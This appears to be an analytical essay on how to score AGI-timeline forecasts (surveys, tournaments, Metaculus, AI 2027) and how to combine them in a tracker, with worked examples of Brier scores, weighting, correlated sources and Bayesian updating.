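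A tracker can start scoring a date forecast before AGI arrives by asking at each year-end whether AGI has arrived by then. Suppose a fast forecaster gives each of the next 20 years a 5% chance of being the year AGI arrives, and a slow forecaster gives each year 1%. After five years without AGI, the squared errors add up to 0.14 for the fast forecaster and 0.006 for the slow one. If AGI then arrives in the sixth year, the ranking reverses, with totals over all 20 year-ends of 2.7 for the fast forecaster and 11.4 for the slow one.

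Until the event happens, a forecast of "never" gets the best possible score, so interim scores can penalise early dates but not late ones. In Michie's 1973 poll, 37 of the 62 answers gave dates that have now passed. Those answers were too early unless today's systems count as intelligent at adult human level. The other 25 people chose "more than 50 years", and their answers can't yet be scored as too late.

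### Milestones from the 2016 survey

Some of the narrower forecasts in the 2016 AI Impacts survey can now be checked. Levermore (2023) checked 32 tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Respondents had estimated when a leading lab would be able to achieve each task within a year, so he allowed for that year and scored their forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, while the experts had expected about 9. Their median answers had a Brier score of 0.21.

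He then tested whether different dates would have scored better. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. As a group, the experts' forecasts were neither much too early nor much too late.

A score of 0.21 is still unimpressive. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.215. Nobody knew that share in advance, though, and Levermore counted any forecast between 10% and 50% as 10%, which worsened the experts' score. The experts also had some idea of which tasks would come first, since shuffling their forecasts among the tasks at random would give a worse score, about 0.27 on average.

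More than 70% of the total error comes from six tasks that the experts gave about a 10% chance and AI achieved, including writing Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. They gave roughly even odds to folding laundry, winning at *StarCraft* and learning Atari games in 20 minutes, none of which had happened. Their average was about right because they underestimated progress in language and coding and overestimated it in games and robotics.

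There are so few tasks that the verdict on one can affect the score. Reclassifying a single task, explaining one's own game play, changed Levermore's score from 0.19 to 0.21.

### Who was too slow on AI capabilities

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

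| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' lead did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because they are more optimistic about technology in general and AI happened to be the field where optimism was right. Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

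A crowd that expected AGI early did much better at forecasting benchmark results. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people. The AI Digest, an AI forecasting and explainer site, had recruited the forecasters mainly through X and its newsletter. Many also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the outcome 80% of the time.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
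|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

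The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were far too low, later ones were about ten points too high, and the errors cancelled out.

The same people did worse on risk. In the survey, they estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for cyberattacks, for model autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their median estimates were 60%, 65% and 30%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

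The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel underestimated the pace of progress on all three of its best-known capability questions. On LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems, the median expert forecast a score of 14% by the end of 2026, but GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different version of the problem set.

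Todd, a panel member, forecast a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 94% by September. Models had roughly reached the panel's year-end forecast for the 80% time horizon by spring, while Todd's own forecast of six hours still looked on track in October.

He traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as one from 10% to nearly 20%, so a score can rise slowly for years and then steeply. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

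Forecasts about mathematics appear to have missed by the most. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median date for AI solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that the panel's median expert later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium problem. Mathematicians may take years to validate it, but if it holds up, the survey's median date was almost three decades too late.

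### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that events in 2025 moved about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. One of the scenario's worst predictions was that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, when it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion.

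The group then uses the overall pace to adjust its dates. The scenario's takeoff, in which AI automates coding and goes on to superintelligence, begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after:

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

The 65% figure puts the start of takeoff in December 2027, but it depends on how the graders average the predictions. Grouping them by category gives 58% to 66%, while taking the median of the individual predictions, seven of which concern computing power, gives 84%. The averaging method alone can move the estimated start of takeoff from about May 2027 to April 2028.

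The 17% score for AI's speed-up of research also needs careful reading, because it measures the pace of change, not the level reached. One of the graders explained in a reply to Second Thoughts that the score was so low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

By August 2026, the overall figure had risen to 70–90%. The AI Futures Project had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come out badly, so the rise doesn't show that events had caught up with the scenario. Some of the scenario's political predictions for 2026 also failed. China had not merged its AI projects, and the survey that the group uses to measure AI's public prominence showed no increase. The group calls the prominence prediction its biggest error. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that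 it predicted the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Grading predictions without probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. By 2026 it had graded 69, of which 33 were hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. State of AI Report (2026) gives its accuracy as 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions. With half credit, accuracy for the 2018 to 2024 editions was 75% on industry and 63% on research, but 38% on both investment and geopolitics.

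These percentages can't show whether the writers are good forecasters, because they gave no probabilities for their predictions. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had an 80% chance. The writers also grade themselves, sometimes generously. In 2021 they predicted that an image-recognition model with a tenth of the best model's parameters would match its accuracy. The model they counted as a hit had about a fifth of the parameters and was slightly less accurate.

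State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) finds that the report's forecasts more often get the timing wrong than the direction. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. It marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. One of the open predictions in the 2026 paper reads only "AGI 2027", which nobody can grade without a definition of AGI.

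### Jobs, growth and company leaders

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is little reason to favor late AGI dates, because many people who predicted early dates expected the same. Todd, for example, gave AGI a significant chance by 2030 but still wrote that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while.

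Forecasts of AI adoption have been too low in some cases and too high in others. The panel expected workers to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The State of AI Report overestimated shopping by AI agents, predicting that it would bring a major retailer more than 5% of its online sales. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI thinks its results largely fit this pattern, except for revenue, which grew 4.8-fold in a year when even enthusiasts expected two- or threefold growth.

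Company leaders were the main group to overestimate how fast AI would progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions and counts four as misses. Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. In the fourth, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The site graded his prediction on the number of radiologists, which grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That tests whether AI replaced radiologists, but Hinton's claim was also about whether AI would read scans better than they do.

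The site picks the most prominent predictions, so one hit in five isn't a fair estimate of anyone's general accuracy. Grading by hit or miss also treats a delay of a few months like a delay of decades. Todd is less critical, and thinks someone who assumed that leaders' six-month predictions would take six to eighteen months would have done well. Timing was also a problem for a forecast in *2025 in AI predictions*, which gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The forecast failed, with a Brier score of 0.36, but OpenAI announced its solution less than nine months after the deadline.

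Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is the next forecast to reach its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at about 6%. This estimate relies on a definition its author supplied, because Anthropic's was too vague to score.

### What short-range accuracy says about AGI dates

Underestimating benchmark progress suggests that a person's AGI date is too late only if both forecasts rest on the same beliefs. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who argues that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores imply. A result that both considered equally likely is not evidence for one view over the other. Questions about how much paid work AI completes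 without supervision would distinguish their views better.

Direct tests have so far found no link between people's forecasting accuracy and their AI timelines or estimates of long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who gave later dates scored only 0.07 better on average, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that size would arise by chance 39% of the time. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, including risks from AI.

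Those tests are weak because few questions have been settled. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers. Open Philanthropy (2023) found that 69 of the 111 AI questions it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 had resolved clearly by June 2023. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from an essay that forecast AGI by 2027. Only one has a clear verdict, a miss about open-source models. Three others are rated "on track", but that rating is also a forecast.

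The settled questions are also a selected set, because people write questions about benchmarks that already exist and that a computer can score, and AI developers often train for those benchmarks. Underestimating progress on such tests may therefore be weak evidence about forecasts for work that requires judgement or physical skill. The choice of questions can also change how accurate a whole platform appears. Metaculus's crowd once had a reported Brier score of 0.237 on AI, barely better than always saying 50%, but *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* shows that this score came from a small subset of questions. Across 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, the crowd clearly beat simple baselines.

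### Turning scores into weights

A tracker can give more weight to forecasters who assigned higher probabilities to what happened:

New weight ∝ old weight × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities a forecaster gave to the n outcomes that occurred. If the experts and superforecasters start with equal weights, applying the formula to the tournament's four AI results gives the experts about 65 times the superforecasters' weight, or 98% of the total.

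That calculation wrongly treats the four results as independent. Better language models raised all three benchmark scores and helped win the Olympiad gold, so anyone who underestimated the models would have been wrong about all four. If the results count as one observation, the ratio falls from 65 to its fourth root, about 2.8, and the experts get 74% of the weight. The correct ratio is between 2.8 and 65, but four results are too few to narrow that range.

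The tournament's median dates for advanced AI were 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. Their weighted average is 2053 with equal weights, 2050 with 74% of the weight on the experts, and 2046 with 98%. The date moves by up to seven years depending on the assumed correlation, which nobody has measured. Adding the green-technology questions would shift some weight back to the superforecasters.

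Combining people's forecasts has much better support than choosing between groups. In the tournament, the median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain more than five times the largest gap between groups. But the median didn't beat a formula that extended the current trend. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) also found that his forecasts were more accurate where he could extrapolate numbers than where he relied on a few bullish experts. For now, anyone tracking timelines has good reason to weight groups equally and to check their near-term forecasts against a trend line.

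The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The formula would multiply the experts' relative weight by nine if he has said so and reduce it by 8% if he hasn't.

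## Putting the sources together in one tracker

A tracker shows estimates from several sources side by side or merges them into one date. Either way, its builders have to deal with mismatched definitions and sources that draw on one another.

### The trackers that exist

Goodheart Labs' AGI Timelines Dashboard combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. On 23 May 2026 it gave a median of 2031 and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. The platforms use different tests for AGI, so some of that 16-year range would remain even if every forecaster agreed about the technology.

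*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), from FutureSearch, the forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, charts forecasts from thirteen named people, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. FutureSearch treats them all as forecasting when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. It also rounds the date each forecast was made to one of four points between 2023 and April 2026. In the forum version, *A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines*, the author apologises for having guessed or extrapolated some of the 80% intervals.

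Most of the dates moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, the dates from Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Metaculus moved later, and only Todd's moved earlier. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who haven't changed their minds have little reason to publish a new date, and because five of the fifteen series come from contributors to *AI 2027*.

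A week earlier, FutureSearch (2026) charted some of the same people's dates for superhuman coders, which it used as a proxy for AGI. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates follow the same pattern on both charts, but a single series that combined dates from the two would mix forecasts of different events.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, written by Todd for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, keeps its sources separate and compares the years by which five groups see a 25% chance of AGI.

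| Group | When they answered | 25% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters | 2023 | About 2029 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | About 2032 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2047 |

The dates span 21 years, but the group with the latest date answered before ChatGPT came out. Todd puts "some weight on all the groups" without saying how much, and concludes only that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility. Such a table also goes out of date easily. The article's text, updated in February 2026, gives Metaculus's 25% date as 2029, while the table still has 2027.

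### What the April 2026 review found missing

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field, though not systematically, partly because most of the literature is on blogs and forums. They found no resolved AGI forecasts to test anyone's calibration against and no real-time indicators of AI capabilities. There were few independent models, definitions were incompatible, and benchmarks quickly lost their value. Nobody had systematically tried to reproduce the most influential models or check them for coding errors.

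They also rate each kind of evidence for robustness, meaning its consistency and independence, not its accuracy. They rate the general shift towards earlier dates "high", along with trends in computing power and investment, and rate specific dates "low".

A tracker can fill only some of these gaps. Storing definitions and model assumptions in a standard form would make it easier to see why two models disagree, but a tracker can't produce resolved AGI forecasts or independent models. Sarma and colleagues also want dashboards to show how many research engineering tasks AI agents complete, how models perform on tests of dangerous capabilities, and how widely agents are used in safety-critical settings. AI companies hold much of this information, so an outside tracker would depend on what they agreed to share.

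### What to record

Each estimate needs its own record, with enough detail for someone else to judge whether it can be compared with another. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI is an example of the detail needed.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact question | When will most panellists agree that a commercially available AI system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation? |
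| Condition | Most panellists agree before 2100, to which they give an 80% chance |
| Population | AI experts on the institute's panel |
| Field date | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
| Publication date | 2 June 2026 |
| 10%, 50% and 90% points | 50% by 2050 (the published range is 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065) |
| Method version | Wave 8, probably the median of individual answers |

The tracker should leave the 10% and 90% points blank here, or label them as the builder's estimates. Otherwise, users would mistake values from a fitted curve for the panel's opinion.

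The exact wording shows what kind of event the estimate refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products, and a measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The institute's question falls between the first two stages because it requires a system that people can buy.

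The conditions attached to forecasts can change within one series. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* clarifies that its forecasts assume AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". In another forecast, the group assumes only that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown. A short delay for safety testing would break the first condition but probably not the second.

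The same update shows why the method needs a version number. The group changed its model to account for the training AI companies must do before they benefit from better software. This change made very fast progress after automation less likely. Some authors also adjusted other parameters, and the group made small changes to the code. If a tracker stored only the resulting dates, nobody could later tell whether a date moved because of these changes or because of new evidence.

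Respondents could draw only on what they knew by the field date, and other forecasters could react to their answers only from the publication date. When a source corrects an old result, as AI Impacts did when it changed the date from its 2022 survey from 2059 to 2060, the tracker should add a new version and keep the original so that people can still check what readers saw at the time.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

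In spring 2026, experts on the institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The eight-year difference can't show which group is more optimistic, because the two surveys differ in the event being forecast, the population surveyed and the condition attached to the forecast.

A source's movement over time avoids much of this problem. Suppose a source's date D is the group's underlying view V, plus an offset b that comes from its definition and methods, plus random error e. Subtracting the first wave from the second removes the offset:

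D₂ − D₁ = (V₂ − V₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

This works only if the offset stays the same, and it doesn't remove the random error in either wave. "The beauty of public forecasting is tracking the change over time," writes Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch's comparison. Changing a definition makes that change hard to measure.

These are recent changes in three sources for which both ends of the comparison use roughly the same question.

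| Source and event | Period | Median date | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | October 2023 to December 2024 | 2047 to 2042 | 5 years earlier |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour (FAOL) | October 2023 to December 2024 | 2116 to 2098 | 18 years earlier |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | February to October 2025 | July 2032 to June 2033 | 11 months later |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2025 to July 2026 | June 2033 to October 2032 | 8 months earlier |
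| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2025 to July 2026 | October 2027 to August 2028 | 10 months later |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | January to February 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | About 1 year later |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | December 2025 to April 2026 | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | About 1½ years earlier |
| Lifland, automated coder | December 2025 to April 2026 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | About 1½ years earlier |

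The three sources in the table have no month in common, which matters when comparing their shifts. AI Impacts' latest answers are from December 2024, before the other sources' periods begin, so its shift towards earlier dates doesn't contradict Metaculus's shift towards later ones in 2025.

Metaculus and the AI Futures authors do overlap. Both sets of forecasts moved later during 2025, although the AI Futures shift in December came largely from a changed assumption in the model. In the following months, forecasts moved earlier for both authors and for the harder Metaculus question, but later for the easier one. The passing of time is enough to explain that exception. Part of Kokotajlo's shift in April came from lowering the threshold for an automated coder, so that row also reflects more than a change of view.

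Measuring shifts in years also exaggerates changes in distant dates. The FAOL date moved more than three times as far as the HLMI date, but the wait for HLMI fell by a slightly larger percentage. It fell 25%, from 24 years to 18, while the wait for FAOL fell 20%, from 93 years to 74.

The measured shift in a forecast can depend on the exact dates compared. 80,000 Hours reports that Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved two years later over the year to February 2026. But the median moved only two months between February 2025 and March 2026, from July to September 2032. The discrepancy could arise because 80,000 Hours started in January 2025, when the forecast may have been earlier, and rounded to whole years. A tracker that stored daily readings would show whether this is the explanation.

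### Counting the same evidence twice

Sarma and colleagues call surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power independent methods, and argue that their agreement strengthens the case that AGI is closer than people used to think. They also warn that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. This warning applies to their own evidence. They document the shift to shorter timelines with the AI Impacts survey, Metaculus and Todd's article, but Todd's article largely summarizes sources that include the other two. They then cite an "independent" European assessment that reviewed the same evidence and that RAND also published.

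Some people also appear in more than one source. Todd is on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and in FutureSearch's chart. Lifland helped lead Samotsvety, co-wrote the AI Futures forecasts and is also in the chart. Counting each of these sources separately counts their views more than once.

The sources also share inputs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* explains that direct evidence on the automation of AI research has been scarce, so researchers have used proxies such as METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project built its original coder forecast on METR's chart, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict it, and many people who forecast on Metaculus have presumably seen it. If METR's tasks misrepresent progress, all three sources could be wrong in the same direction.

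Company forecasts and spending can overlap in the same way. An executive who expects AGI soon may approve hundreds of billions of dollars of investment because of that forecast, so the spending may not be separate evidence for the early date. Sarma and colleagues add that a company might also invest just because it fears falling behind a competitor.

A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If n sources are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent sources:

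Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With five sources and a correlation of 0.6:

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.5

Suppose each source is typically wrong by ten years. The average of five independent sources would typically be wrong by 4.5 years, but with this correlation it would be wrong by 8.2. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding one source with unrelated errors would help much more. With the right weight, it would raise the effective number of independent sources from about 1.5 to 2.5.

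The correlation of 0.6 is invented, and nobody can measure the real one for AGI dates until AGI arrives. Using the correlation between revisions instead would be a mistake, because sources that receive the same good evidence should revise their estimates in the same direction. A tracker could estimate how often sources make the same mistakes on short-range questions, though those errors may have different causes from errors about AGI.

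### Updating on a capability result

A tracker can also use a new capability result directly, without waiting for the next survey. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose the tracker puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at 40%, and METR then reports that a model can complete month-long software projects 80% of the time. Suppose also that this result had a 60% chance of appearing by now if AGI will arrive by 2035, and a 20% chance if it won't. The new probability is:

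(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 67%

The size of the update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. Here the ratio is 3, so the odds of AGI by 2035 rise from 2:3 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. A ratio of 2 would give 57% and a ratio of 5 would give 77%. People who disagree about whether software skills carry over to other work will choose different ratios, so it helps to publish the likelihoods with the forecast, and ideally to choose them before the result appears.

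A month later, a survey finds that experts have raised their own estimates. They may have done so because they saw METR's result, which the tracker has already counted. If the tracker gave the survey a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds would rise to 4 to 1 and the probability to 80%, but some or all of that increase could come from counting METR's result twice.

What matters is how likely the survey's answers were once METR's result was known:

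P(result and survey | AGI) = P(result | AGI) × P(survey | result, AGI)

If the experts would have reacted the same way whether or not AGI is coming by 2035, the last term is the same in both cases, so the survey's ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 67%. If the experts also have information that isn't in the tracker, such as how well an unreleased model performs, their answers deserve some weight. With invented likelihoods of 50% and 40% for the survey, the ratio is 1.25 and the probability rises to 71%.

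The tracker also counts METR's result twice if it starts from the new survey and then updates on the result, because the survey answers already reflect it. The field date in each record helps prevent this. If a survey wave was still open when the result appeared, as the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth wave was for the Claude Mythos Preview result, the tracker also needs the date of each answer.

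### One number or several series

Many people will look at only one number. A single headline date gives them a quick answer and stops them from choosing whichever series supports what they already think. Pooling forecasts can also cancel some individual errors. Atkinson pooled forecasts across publications by fitting a gamma curve to each one in an Epoch collection and combining the curves with the geometric mean of odds, which gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 and a median of 2043. *Frontier Watch*, a small monitoring project, goes further and reduces capability signals and expert judgement to an index between 0 and 1. The index is easy to plot, but nobody can check whether a value such as 0.6 was right.

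Pooling different questions can hide changes in the estimates, because their movements can cancel out. For example, the dates for Metaculus's two AGI questions moved in opposite directions between October 2025 and July 2026, so a dashboard that averaged them would have shown a shift of only one month, from August to September 2030.

A pooled date can even move later because AI has advanced. If AI passed all the tests for weakly general AI tomorrow, that question would close, and the pooled date on a dashboard that dropped it would move from September 2030 to October 2032.

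A pooled median can also fall on a date that few individual forecasters would give. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that thinks scaling up current methods will produce AGI by the early 2030s, and another that expects deep learning to hit fundamental limits and puts AGI in the 2050s or later. An equal mix of the two camps' forecasts could have a median around 2040, which neither camp expects. Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers study the assumptions behind the forecasts instead of averaging the dates.

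Separate series avoid these problems, but they are harder to read. Someone who sees eight lines may give up or look only at the one they recognise. Explaining why one line moves later while another moves earlier also takes work.

A tracker should by default show separate series, grouped by event, with the condition and field date next to each one. To produce a headline figure, the builder can pool the forecasts within a group, using published weights that allow for overlap. When a source joins or leaves, the builder should recalculate the old values with the new set of sources and show both versions for a while, so users can see how much of any jump comes from the change of sources.
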